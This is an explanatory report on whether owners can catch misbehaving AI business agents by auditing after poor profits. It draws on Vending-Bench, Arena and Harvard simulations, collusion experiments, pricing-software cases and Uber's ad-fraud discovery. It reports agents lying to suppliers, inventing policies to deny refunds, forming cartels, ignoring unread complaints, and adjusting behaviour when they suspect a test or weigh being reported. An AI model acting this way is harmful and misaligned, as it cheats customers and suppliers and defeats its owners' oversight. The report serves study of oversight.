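An owner who audited every agent with a balance below $10,000 would examine GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5, but not GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5 or Grok 4.7. One of the two audited agents lied to suppliers, and the other has one of the better records in the table. Raising the threshold to $12,000 would add Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 but still miss GPT-6 Sol. A threshold of $15,000 would catch every agent in the table that lied, but the owner would have to audit all of them except the best earner. It would also include GPT-5.5, which averaged only $7,524 and quoted real prices to its suppliers.

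### Why the balance is such a poor guide

The most honest model in the table earned the most, so these results don't show that dishonesty is profitable. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 paid every refund customers asked for and still beat Opus 4.7, which received hundreds of requests and paid none. An agent's balance is a poor guide to its honesty mainly because models differ so much in skill. An able, honest agent can earn more than a dishonest one that bargains badly.

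Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception or attempts to gain power over competitors that earlier Claude models had shown, although Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, less often than before. It also earned much less than its predecessors. It wired about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 could negotiate, and often left its vending machine mostly empty. An owner who waited for bad results before auditing would have investigated Opus 4.8 long before Opus 4.7, and would have missed the dishonesty of the more profitable agent.

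The refunds show how little misconduct can affect profit. If Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol faced similar requests, refusing them saved Opus 5 about $646 over six games, or $108 a game. That is around 1% of Opus 5's average solo balance, which Andon Labs gives with a margin of about $2,100 either way. If this margin describes the ordinary spread between runs, the savings raise the balance by only a twentieth of that spread. An owner who audits the worst 10% of results would then have about a 9% chance of auditing an agent that refuses refunds. The refusals barely change the agent's chance of an audit, so they are close to the case of misconduct that leaves profit unchanged. The effect on customers was considerably larger, because they lost nearly all the money they asked for.

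### Reports to management

An owner who looks only at profit may still hear complaints from those the agent has harmed, such as a cheated supplier or a rival. In the Arena, models can similarly report one another by emailing "management".

GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly reported Opus 5's price-fixing. Each report received the same automatic reply, which TechRepublic, quoting TechCrunch, gives as "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." Nobody acted on the reports, and the game continued as before.

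Auditing an AI business agent only after bad results is like opening a complaints inbox only after a bad month. The owner doesn't have to search for the misconduct, because customers, suppliers or rivals have already noticed it and written it down. They can also complain in profitable months, when results wouldn't trigger an audit. Some complaints would be false, since a rival has its own reasons for wanting an investigation, but checking a specific accusation against the logs would take far less work than checking a whole month's records.

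The possibility of being reported seems to affect some models. Andon Labs quotes reasoning in which Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent would report it for collusion, noted that the rules did not seem to forbid coordinating prices, and went ahead. It then raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. In another case it declined to collude because it was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons for the same choice. Models that hold back for fear of a penalty may behave worse once they learn that messages to the management address never lead to one, although the Arena results don't include a comparison with a working address.

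### The Harvard study

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School ran a larger experiment with Andon Labs. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* reports that they gave 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek v3.2 and GPT-5.1, a simulated vending machine to run for a year. A model worked alone in some experiments, while in others four agents shared a market and could email one another. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit, without encouraging or forbidding them to break rules.

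The misconduct was much like what Andon Labs itself found. Agents denied refunds by describing defects as normal product variation, or cited company policies that did not exist. Three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed when one member discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices. In Soltes's interpretation of the logs, the agents did all of this deliberately to increase profit.

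Soltes and Jung also charged each agent for the tokens it used, on top of the $2 daily fee, so considering a complaint reduced its balance. In the logs, agents at first weighed refund requests with some care, then dismissed most of them, often without reading them. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, attention had become costly, and the agents withdrew it from the task that earned no money.

Real owners pay for tokens too. Andon Labs puts the cost of one simulated year at $104 for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra. An owner who tells an agent to keep its running costs down may therefore be unintentionally asking it to stop reading complaints. The profit figure would improve because the agent would use fewer tokens and would not pay refunds on complaints it hadn't read.

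An auditor is also much more likely to miss a complaint that an agent never read than one it read and rejected. A rejection leaves a decision and perhaps a reason, such as an invented policy, that the auditor could question. When the agent never read the complaint, the auditor has to look for something the agent failed to do, and the only record is an unanswered email.

The Harvard results are not fully independent of Andon Labs', because Soltes and Jung worked with the company and used a very similar setting. The models they tested are also older than those in the table. The study is valuable for its breadth, since a pattern across 20 models from several developers is hard to attribute to one company's training methods.

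### Evidence from other tasks

Vending machines are a narrow base for general conclusions, but two experiments from 2025 studied the problem in other ways. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) examined the effects of training instead of instructions. They had small language models write sales pitches, election speeches and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on whatever the audiences preferred. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In the election task, 4.9% more votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

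An owner watching the sales figures in that experiment would have seen a modest improvement and no reason to investigate. However, the audiences were language models simulating people, and real customers may punish deception more or less than these models did. The increases are also relative, so a very large percentage increase can start from a low base.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 40 workplace scenarios. Each is a task with many steps in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. One version of each scenario directly orders the agent to reach the result, and the other only creates pressure through the target. Across 12 models, the share of runs with violations ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine models were between 30% and 50%. When later asked to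 judge their own actions, the same models often recognised them as unethical. More capable models didn't reliably commit fewer violations, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the most capable, had the highest rate.

Violations were rare with one model, even under pressure, and were the usual outcome with another. The choice of model therefore matters a good deal, but an owner can't make it by comparing profits, because violations often allowed agents to meet their targets.

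### Objections to the simulations

Critics of Vending-Bench argue that its instructions encourage misconduct. A model told that only the balance counts, and that it should do whatever it takes, might reasonably infer that its owner wants it to use ruthless tactics. The Arena can add to the pressure. *Andon Labs*, an online summary of the company's tests for Anthropic, describes a prompt for Claude Mythos Preview that threatened the lowest-earning agents with shutdown. People who lie in a board game are usually honest elsewhere, and perhaps the models treat the Arena as that kind of game.

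The objection has some merit, since explicit rules change behaviour. TechRepublic cites the Manager Coercion Benchmark, a test in which a clear instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. An owner who forbids false quotes and tells the agent to honour lawful refunds will probably see much less misconduct than Andon Labs did. The misconduct rates in Vending-Bench are therefore a poor estimate of the rates in a shop whose agent has clear rules.

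But the instructions can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra worked towards the same goal as Grok 4.7 and did not lie. Soltes and Jung's agents broke rules without being encouraged to, and El and Zou's models became more deceptive even when told to be truthful. Many owners will also write prompts like Andon Labs', because "maximise profit" is the obvious thing to ask of a business agent. Some may even like the vagueness. Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. People cheated more when they could hand a task to an AI, especially if they could set it a general goal without asking outright for dishonesty.

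A second problem is that the models may detect that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons like this might treat real customers better. But Fable 5 was inconsistent. In a single run, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

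Suspicion can also make a model more careful. Claude Fable 5.2 spent its simulated year wondering whether it was taking a test, 新智元 reports, and recalled details of the research paper on Vending-Bench, such as the reference price and base level of sales that the simulation gives every product. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It was partly right, because Andon Labs' published description of the test lists bankrupt suppliers and refund demands among the difficulties. Fable 5.2 placed only small orders, which did not qualify for wholesale prices, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. It finished twelfth, with $9,628. Andon Labs attributes the poor result only partly to this reluctance to take risks.

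So AI agents that know they are being tested could misbehave either more or less than they would in a real shop, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger. Tests in businesses with real customers would settle the question better. Andon Labs has started one, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI agents try to build real companies, but by early December 2026 the companies had made few sales and were losing small sums. Some real shops run by AI agents have also lost money. These losses make it hard to use such businesses to study misconduct that raises profit.

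The number of runs is also small. Andon Labs ran each new model alone six times and played four Arena games. A model that lies in a third of its runs would get through six without a lie about 9% of the time, so Astra's clean record is encouraging but not conclusive. The small sample also makes the rankings uncertain. The gap of about $1,560 between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is smaller than the margin of error on Opus 5's average. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

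One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can earn good results while mistreating people, and a log that contains both the true price and the false one is good documentation. Six simulated years per model can't show how often this happens in ordinary commerce.

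## Pricing software that loses money and pricing software that overcharges

Sellers have used pricing software for much longer than they have used AI agents, so its record includes mistakes that real customers paid for or profited from. Some of this software follows a fixed rule, some learns from past sales, and a few newer products use language models. An owner deciding when to audit an agent can learn from who noticed each mistake, how they noticed it, and how long it took.

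### A $23 million book and a one-penny sale

In April 2011 a bookseller on Amazon asked $23,698,655.93 for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. A researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory found the listing while trying to buy a copy, and Eisen explains in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* how two sellers together produced the price.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which made it the cheapest by a little. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone placed an order, so it needed a margin. Each full round multiplied bordeebook's price by

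0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684.

Because the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1, the price rose by about 27% a round and doubled roughly every three rounds. When the laboratory first looked, profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, which implies a bordeebook price of about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds bring bordeebook's price to $23.7 million.

On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. Someone at profnath had presumably stepped in, but bordeebook's price could have dropped without anyone there noticing. If the spiral began at about $135, it had run for about 51 rounds, which would take seven weeks at one round a day.

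The mistake cost the sellers very little. An unsold book has the same effect on monthly profit whether it is priced at $100 or $23 million, so an owner waiting for a bad month would not have found the mistake.

On the evening of 12 December 2014, prices fell for British traders who used RepricerExpress, a program that adjusts prices on Amazon to keep them competitive. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) describes a self-reinforcing loop that repriced goods down to a penny. Two programs can produce such a loop if each sets its price by multiplying the other's by less than 1. If each undercuts the other by 1%, a round multiplies the price by 0.9801, and a £20 item reaches a penny after about 380 rounds, which takes just over an hour at one round every ten seconds.

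The fault began after seven o'clock. ChannelX (2014), a news site for online sellers, reports that the company had a fix in place by eight, but some sellers had already made many hundreds of sales. Buyers posted about the bargains that evening. Restoring the old prices took a few more hours (Bold, 2014). Amazon told Business Insider that it had cancelled the vast majority of the orders, but some goods had already left the warehouse. A video games retailer had shipped goods worth £10,990.78, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), and Fortune reports losses of up to $30,000.

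Auditing after bad results should handle this kind of error well, but an owner who waited for December's profit would have learned of it nearly three weeks late. The surge in orders gave a much faster warning, and the damage stayed fairly small mainly because Amazon could cancel those orders.

### Zillow's homes

Zillow, an American property company, lost far more, and the problem did show up in its accounts. Its service Zillow Offers bought and resold homes, using computer price forecasts to help decide what to pay. In November 2021, Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). It closed the service and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its workforce. According to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow had bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold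 only 3,032. The write-down averages about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter.

Zillow recognised the loss within about four months of the earliest of those purchases, because it had to value its unsold homes for the quarterly accounts. The loss was hard to foresee from earlier profit figures. The part of the company that bought and sold homes lost about $118 million in the first half of 2021, less than the $178 million it lost in the same months of 2020. A business that expects to lose money while it grows has no obvious profit level at which to start an investigation.

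Rich Barton, then chief executive, said that home prices had proved far less predictable than the company expected. It is hard to separate the losses caused by the forecasts from those caused by people's decision to buy so many homes based on them.

People who sold their homes to Zillow for too much had no reason to complain, and neither did people who bought video games for a penny. When pricing software loses money this way, the owner may be the only person with an interest in finding out, so it makes sense to check the owner's accounts.

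### German petrol stations

A buyer who pays slightly too much usually has no way of knowing what the price would otherwise have been. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, is the most careful attempt to work out that price in a real market. The stations must report every price change to a government unit in real time, so the economists could follow each station's prices, but they did not know which stations used pricing software.

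The researchers inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from changes in how the stations set prices. Software that learns from past pricing became widely available to German stations in 2017, and its makers promised that it would react rapidly and constantly to the market. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain in a summary with the same title as the study that the team tracked four measures for each station: how often it changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these breaks came within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

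Stations that buy software may also have more ambitious managers, who could raise margins without it. To get around this, the economists used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software as a sign that headquarters was promoting it. A decision at headquarters is less likely to depend on the circumstances of a single station.

Estimated this way, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, with increases only at stations that had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have raised margins at stations without competitors too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition.

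In the January 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which used three markers of adoption instead of four, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a two-station market had adopted pricing software. Around the same time, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow an increase. The economists think the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, also takes the delay as a sign that learning matters.

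According to the draft, prices rose by 4 cents a litre where both stations adopted the software. That adds €2 to a 50-litre tank, or €52 a year for a driver who fills up every two weeks. Few drivers could have noticed such a small change among the usual movements in petrol prices. The economists needed three years of national data, and their first results came out in 2020, three years after the software arrived.

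The study might count a brand as an adopter when it had changed its pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason, and the data do not show which program a station used. The economists also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. A station owner may not have understood why margins had improved, and one who checked pricing only after bad results would have had no reason to investigate.

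### RealPage, Project Nessie and Instacart

Landlords in the United States have used RealPage software that recommends rents. RealPage had sold such software for well over a decade when the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of it in October 2022. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against the company in 2022 and 2023, whose plaintiffs claimed that the software let landlords coordinate on higher rents. The Justice Department and several states sued in August 2024, alleging that RealPage gathered private data from competing landlords and used it to advise each of them.

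RealPage denied breaking the law and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In November 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department that would restrict its use of competing landlords' private data but included no fine or admission of wrongdoing. Separately, *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) cites Calder-Wang and Kim's finding that a common pricing algorithm in rental housing takes competitors' profits into account. The software therefore recommends rents partly as though the competing buildings had the same owner.

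The allegations about Amazon's Project Nessie come from a lawsuit that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states filed in September 2023. The FTC alleges that Nessie predicted when other online shops would follow an Amazon price increase, raised prices on those products and kept them high once the others had followed. It puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion. It also alleges that Amazon switched Nessie off during its big sales events and the holiday season, when the public was paying more attention to prices.

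Amazon replied that the FTC had grossly mischaracterised the tool. It said Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching from pushing prices to unsustainably low levels, ran for a few years on some products, didn't work as intended and ended several years before the lawsuit. As of 2025, the trial was scheduled to start in February 2027. If the FTC is right, Nessie shows how an overcharge can stay hidden from customers while looking like a success in the company's own figures.

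Shoppers exposed price tests at Instacart, a grocery delivery company, by comparing the prices they were shown. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two campaigning organisations published an investigation in which more than 400 volunteers looked up the same groceries in the same shops at the same time. Instacart offered about three quarters of the items at more than one price, and the highest price was up to 23% above the lowest. The company said that retailers controlled their prices and that the tests were short and random and did not use shoppers' personal data. It ended the tests about two weeks after the report.

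Some shoppers pay less during a price test than they otherwise would, so a test is not necessarily an overcharge. But a shopper who sees only one price cannot tell whether a neighbour is paying less. Instacart bought the company behind the testing software in 2022, so the tests could have been running for up to three years.

### How software learns not to undercut

Rivals can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects to lose by cutting its own. In the simulated four-seller market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each seller earns 0.20 per period if all four charge 2.05, the price a monopolist would choose. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 at the others' expense. But if the others then drop to the competitive price of 1.33, at which no seller can gain by changing its price alone, and the first seller follows, each earns about 0.08.

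If this punishment lasts one period, the seller still earns slightly more by cutting its price (0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42) than by leaving it alone (0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40). If it lasts two periods, the seller earns less by cutting, 0.50 over the three periods instead of 0.60.

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that software can learn to behave this way by trial and error. They used Q-learning, in which a program estimates how much each price will earn in the long run and updates the estimate as results come in. Two such programs, with no way to communicate, learned to answer a price cut with cuts of their own and then gradually return to a high price. The result was important, but its relevance to real businesses was doubtful because the programs needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit them.

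Language models are already trained when a firm starts using them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw the recent prices of both firms, its own sales and profit, and short notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or retaliation.

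Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions. One repeated that the agent should avoid anything that undermined profitability, while the other stated that pricing below the competitor would usually sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. The version that stressed profit led to higher prices and to profits close to those of a monopoly. Most shop owners would probably consider either version harmless.

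They also tested whether the agents' written reasoning affected their prices. They returned a run to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the run continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it did without the change. The main results also held with the newer GPT-5.2.

### Markets with different models

Competing shops may well use different models. Lee tested this in September 2026 with the cheapest models from four companies, all set to minimum reasoning. Four sellers set prices for 200 periods without communicating or knowing how demand worked. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times and measured the results over the last 50 periods.

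The table below gives some of the results. Extra profit is the gain from moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

| Sellers in the market | Average price | Share of the extra profit captured |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 100% |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
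| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers charged the highest prices, which rose so far that customers stopped buying. Their average profits were the lowest of any group and fell below the competitive level. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices got stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit while the agents wrote in their notes that they had a stable cooperative arrangement. An owner who audits after poor profits has a fair chance of catching overcharging this extreme. The Claude sellers kept their prices just below the monopoly level and earned more than twice the competitive profit, which would reassure the same owner.

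Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and tended to settle high, which raised prices across the whole market. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini settled at about 1.85 and DeepSeek at 1.79. DeepSeek's slightly lower price won customers, and it earned roughly a fifth more. The difference lasted because Gemini rarely retaliated. After the first 30 periods, across all its markets, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time.

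The seller that does most to raise the price therefore gains less from it than the sellers that follow it. This complicates using profit to trigger an audit, even when the owner can compare profits with a rival's. The Gemini agent would look like the poor performer and might get an audit, while the DeepSeek agent's owner would have little reason to investigate.

The market with one seller of each model stayed close to competitive prices. It was the only one of the seven mixtures whose difference from the matching single-model markets remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven at once, and on only one of two tests. Lee used one set of instructions and one type of market, and expects the ranking of models to go out of date quickly.

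### From the laboratory to the shop

Economists disagree about how far results like these apply outside the laboratory. Lee mentions the long-standing objection that Q-learning programs can appear to collude simply because they stopped trying other prices too early. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. Most pairs ended up near the competitive price.

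However, pairs that learned only from their own results took a median of about 600,000 periods to get there, which is more than 400 days at one price change a minute. Customers could pay too much for a long time while such programs were learning, even without collusion.

For language models, the set-up made a large difference. Agents that received the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high when they faced each other. Prices drifted towards the competitive level when agents received only summaries of past results and changed their strategy every 25 periods. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor must examine how a business has deployed its agent, as well as the model and its instructions.

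Keppo, Li and colleagues argue in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that ordinary differences between firms can break up collusion. In their experiments, two similar agents that planned for the long term raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase fell to 10% when one agent optimized only for immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Pairing a large model with a smaller one left the increase almost unchanged, at 21%.

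The number of sellers also affected prices, which were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. In Lee's four-seller market, Claude sellers kept prices about 44% above the competitive level and DeepSeek sellers about 13%. Keppo and colleagues also used a DeepSeek model, so their finding that collusion weakens with four sellers may partly reflect their choice of model. The two markets differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

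Evidence from real markets is still thin. Keppo and colleagues note that businesses started using language models for pricing too recently for much public data to exist. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* examines software that bids on behalf of large batteries in Australia's electricity market. Bids from the same software provider move together more than bids from different providers, and this gap widened after a disclosure reform in July 2025. Bids can move together without collusion, though, because identical software tends to react the same way to a hot afternoon.

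The German petrol study remains the best reason to take the laboratory experiments seriously, because margins rose only where every competitor had adopted pricing software, but it covers an older kind of software and one unusually transparent market. The experiments show fairly convincingly how software can learn to keep prices high, but they are poor evidence of how much extra customers are paying.

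### Whether overcharges last longer

On the face of it, the cases support the idea that overcharges last longer than losses:

| Case | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon book | A researcher trying to buy it | Up to about seven weeks |
| One-penny goods | Buyers, sellers and the software company | About an hour |
| Zillow's homes | The company, from its accounts | Up to about four months |
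| German petrol | Economists | About three years |
| RealPage (alleged) | Journalists, then tenants and governments | More than ten years after sales began |
| Project Nessie (alleged) | The FTC | Several years |
| Instacart's tests | Volunteers comparing prices | Up to about three years |

The table exaggerates the difference, because the losses were also much larger relative to the price. A video game priced at a penny is much easier to notice than petrol priced 4 cents a litre too high. The one absurdly high price, the book's, lasted weeks instead of years. Some of the overcharge times are also counted from when the software was introduced, and the harm may have begun later. In Germany it took about a year to appear.

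Nobody has counted the pricing errors that remain undiscovered, and the two kinds probably stay undiscovered for different reasons. Software that has charged 3% too little for five years makes a dull news story even if somebody finds it, and the customers who benefited won't sue. Reporters cover spectacular losses, while lawyers, regulators and economists look for modest overcharges. A collection of known cases would therefore contain quick losses and slow overcharges even if errors in both directions typically lasted equally long. But an overcharge that nobody has found yet may already have lasted longer than any in the table.

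A fairer comparison needs errors of equal size. The shop from the earlier example averages £10,000 a month, and its owner audits any month below £7,440. Suppose a pricing error changes average profit by the same amount every month until an audit finds it. The average wait for an audit is one divided by the monthly chance of one:

| Size of the error | Average wait if it loses money | Average wait if it makes money |
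|---|---|---|
| £600 a month | 6 months | 17 months |
| £2,000 a month | 2.6 months | 88 months |

Under this rule, an overcharge lasts longer than a loss of the same size. But a small loss can also go unnoticed for half a year, so a lack of shocks doesn't mean the prices are right. Real overcharges may end sooner than calculated, because customers who notice them can leave or complain, though most drivers in Germany probably didn't notice.

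### Law on shared pricing algorithms

Competition law in most countries focuses on agreements between competitors. Clark and Ershov explain that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not normally break the law, even if its rivals do the same and prices rise. The legal risk is greater when competitors share one program. If they all give it private data and follow its advice, it can serve as the hub of a cartel even if they never communicate with one another.

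Plaintiffs still have to show some form of agreement, which can be difficult. In January 2023, customers sued hotel operators in Las Vegas, alleging that they used the same revenue software to coordinate high prices. In August 2025, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a case about such software, finding that the hotels' separate licences for it did not restrain competition between them.

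California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, makes such claims easier to bring. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use to recommend or influence prices based on competitors' data. It is illegal to use or distribute one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or to coerce someone into adopting the price it recommends. Plaintiffs also no longer have to rule out, at the start of a case, that the competitors acted independently. New York has gone further for housing by banning software that coordinates rents between landlords.

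AB 325 would probably not cover the behaviour in Lee's experiment. Two shops that separately choose to use different models, tell them to maximise profit and end up with high prices have neither agreed to anything nor coerced anyone. Lee points out that penalising the seller who raised prices would punish the one that gained least. If the penalty fell on the seller with the highest profit instead, it might punish one that had only followed another seller's increase.

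Clark and Ershov discuss other approaches, such as testing pricing software in simulated markets before businesses use it. A program that always punishes price cuts to keep prices high would fail such a test. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, has suggested that firms caught restricting competition might have to prove that their algorithms did not contribute. Rules that cover only the instructions given to the software would be hard to write, since Fish and colleagues found that innocent-looking changes of wording can move prices considerably.

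Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. Glad added that "The model did it" is only "the beginning of the next question". An owner who had examined the agent only after bad months could explain little about how it set prices in profitable months.

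## Advertising fraud that makes the results look better

In the calculations so far, the shop's profit figure was correct, even when the agent had earned some of the profit by cheating customers. In advertising, a dishonest supplier can falsify the figures the owner relies on, so the owner loses money while the reports improve. That supplier is usually an advertising network, a company that places ads on many websites and apps. The employee or AI agent who buys the ads may be honest, but the fraud still makes them look good.

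### How an ad gets credit for a customer

Suppose a company pays advertising networks for each new customer who installs its app because of an ad. Companies usually rely on a measurement firm to work out which installations the ads produced, by matching a record of every ad click with a record of every installation. Under the common last-click rule, the network with the most recent click before an installation gets the credit and the payment. If no click matches, the firm counts the installation as organic, meaning the customer came without an ad.

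Matching is harder for apps than for websites because clicking an ad for an app opens the phone's app store, which breaks the link between the ad and the installation. Kevin Frisch, who ran advertising for new riders at Uber, makes this point in Wytlabs' *How Uber's Advertising Team Combated Ad Fraud Amid Period of Protest*. The measurement firm has to connect the installation to the ad using the phone's identification number or, if the network doesn't supply it, a looser match on details such as the phone's model and internet address.

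A network can therefore earn money by producing clicks instead of customers. In click flooding, also known as click spamming, it reports clicks from thousands of phones whose owners clicked on nothing, then waits for some of them to install the advertised app on their own. Click injection times the false click more precisely. The network offers a free Android app that promises, for example, to save battery power and then runs unnoticed in the background. According to Frisch, when the phone's owner types "Uber" into the app store, the battery app sends a false click at the letter R, just in time to claim credit for the installation.

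These customers are real, and they may spend a lot of money. An advertiser who checks whether they exist will find nothing wrong, because the network lied only about why they came.

### Ten dollars or forty

Suppose an advertiser pays $10 for each installation credited to its ads. In one month, 7,000 people install its app. The measurement firm credits 4,000 of these installations to the ads and counts the other 3,000 as organic, so the advertiser pays $40,000. But the ads caused only 1,000 of those 4,000 installations, and the rest would have happened anyway. The reported cost is $10 per installation, while the true cost is $40,000 ÷ 1,000, or $40.

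If each new customer is worth $25 before advertising costs, the error looks like this:

| | According to the report | In fact |
|---|---|---|
| Installations caused by the ads | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost of each | $10 | $40 |
| Gain or loss from advertising | +$60,000 | −$15,000 |
| Profit with the ads | $135,000 | $135,000 |
| Profit if the ads stopped | $75,000 | $150,000 |

The monthly profit of $135,000 is correct, and the accounts would pass any ordinary check. The mistake is in the last row. The advertiser believes stopping the ads would cost it nearly half its profit, but it would actually raise profit by $15,000.

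An owner who audits after low profits should catch a steady loss like this one if they set the trigger using honest months, as in the shop example. But if networks have been stealing credit since the first campaign, the owner has no honest months to use. The trigger then already allows for the waste, so the fraud doesn't make an audit more likely. Auditing whichever network has the highest cost per installation would be worse, because an honest network has to find new customers and so charges more. A fraudulent network can also make honest ones look expensive by sending a late click and taking credit for customers the honest networks brought in.

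### How Uber found out

Uber's inquiry into its advertising started with a political complaint in early 2017, when its advertising figures gave no reason to investigate. Daily Maverick (2021) reports that Sleeping Giants, an activist group that presses companies to withdraw ads from conservative news sites, repeatedly asked Uber's founder Travis Kalanick on Twitter why Uber was advertising on Breitbart. Kalanick, who was trying to distance himself from President Trump, passed the question on to Frisch in late-night phone calls. Frisch had told the networks to keep Uber's ads off the site, but they kept reappearing there.

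Frisch couldn't tell which network was ignoring the instruction, so he switched off every network whose ads had appeared on Breitbart. Together they accounted for about 10% of spending on new riders. The timing was awkward because many people were deleting the app in protest at the company, but sign-ups hardly fell. Other executives were relieved, while Frisch thought it "a little fishy" and started looking through records of clicks.

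Some apps had apparently produced more clicks on Uber's ads than they had users. Uber later alleged that a network called YouAppi had reported 55,430 clicks a day from a flashlight app with 54,735 daily users, according to AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* Two other networks, BidMotion and Hydrane, said they had bought most of their ads through exchanges such as MoPub, but MoPub knew of no such purchases when Uber asked. Gizmodo Australia describes Uber's claim that reports listed ads on Breitbart under names such as "Magic_Puzzles" and "Snooker_Champion".

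Uber suspended the campaign in March 2017. Frisch, quoted in Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*, says the company switched off $100 million of its $150 million in annual spending and "basically saw no change" in installations. According to Uber's complaint, organic installations rose by almost exactly as much as credited ones fell. In the example above, organic installations would similarly rise from 3,000 to 6,000 when the ads stopped, because false clicks would no longer credit the ads with 3,000 customers who came on their own.

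Frisch gave these round figures in a podcast years later, and other sources differ. The indi.ca blog post *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless* puts the eventual cut at $120 million. Parker reports in *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch Media for 'fake clicks'* that Uber paid Fetch, the agency that placed its mobile ads, only $82.5 million between 2015 and March 2017. These numbers can be consistent if spending grew quickly. Uber said in its complaint that it was spending millions of dollars a week just before the suspension, and $2 million a week would be $104 million a year.

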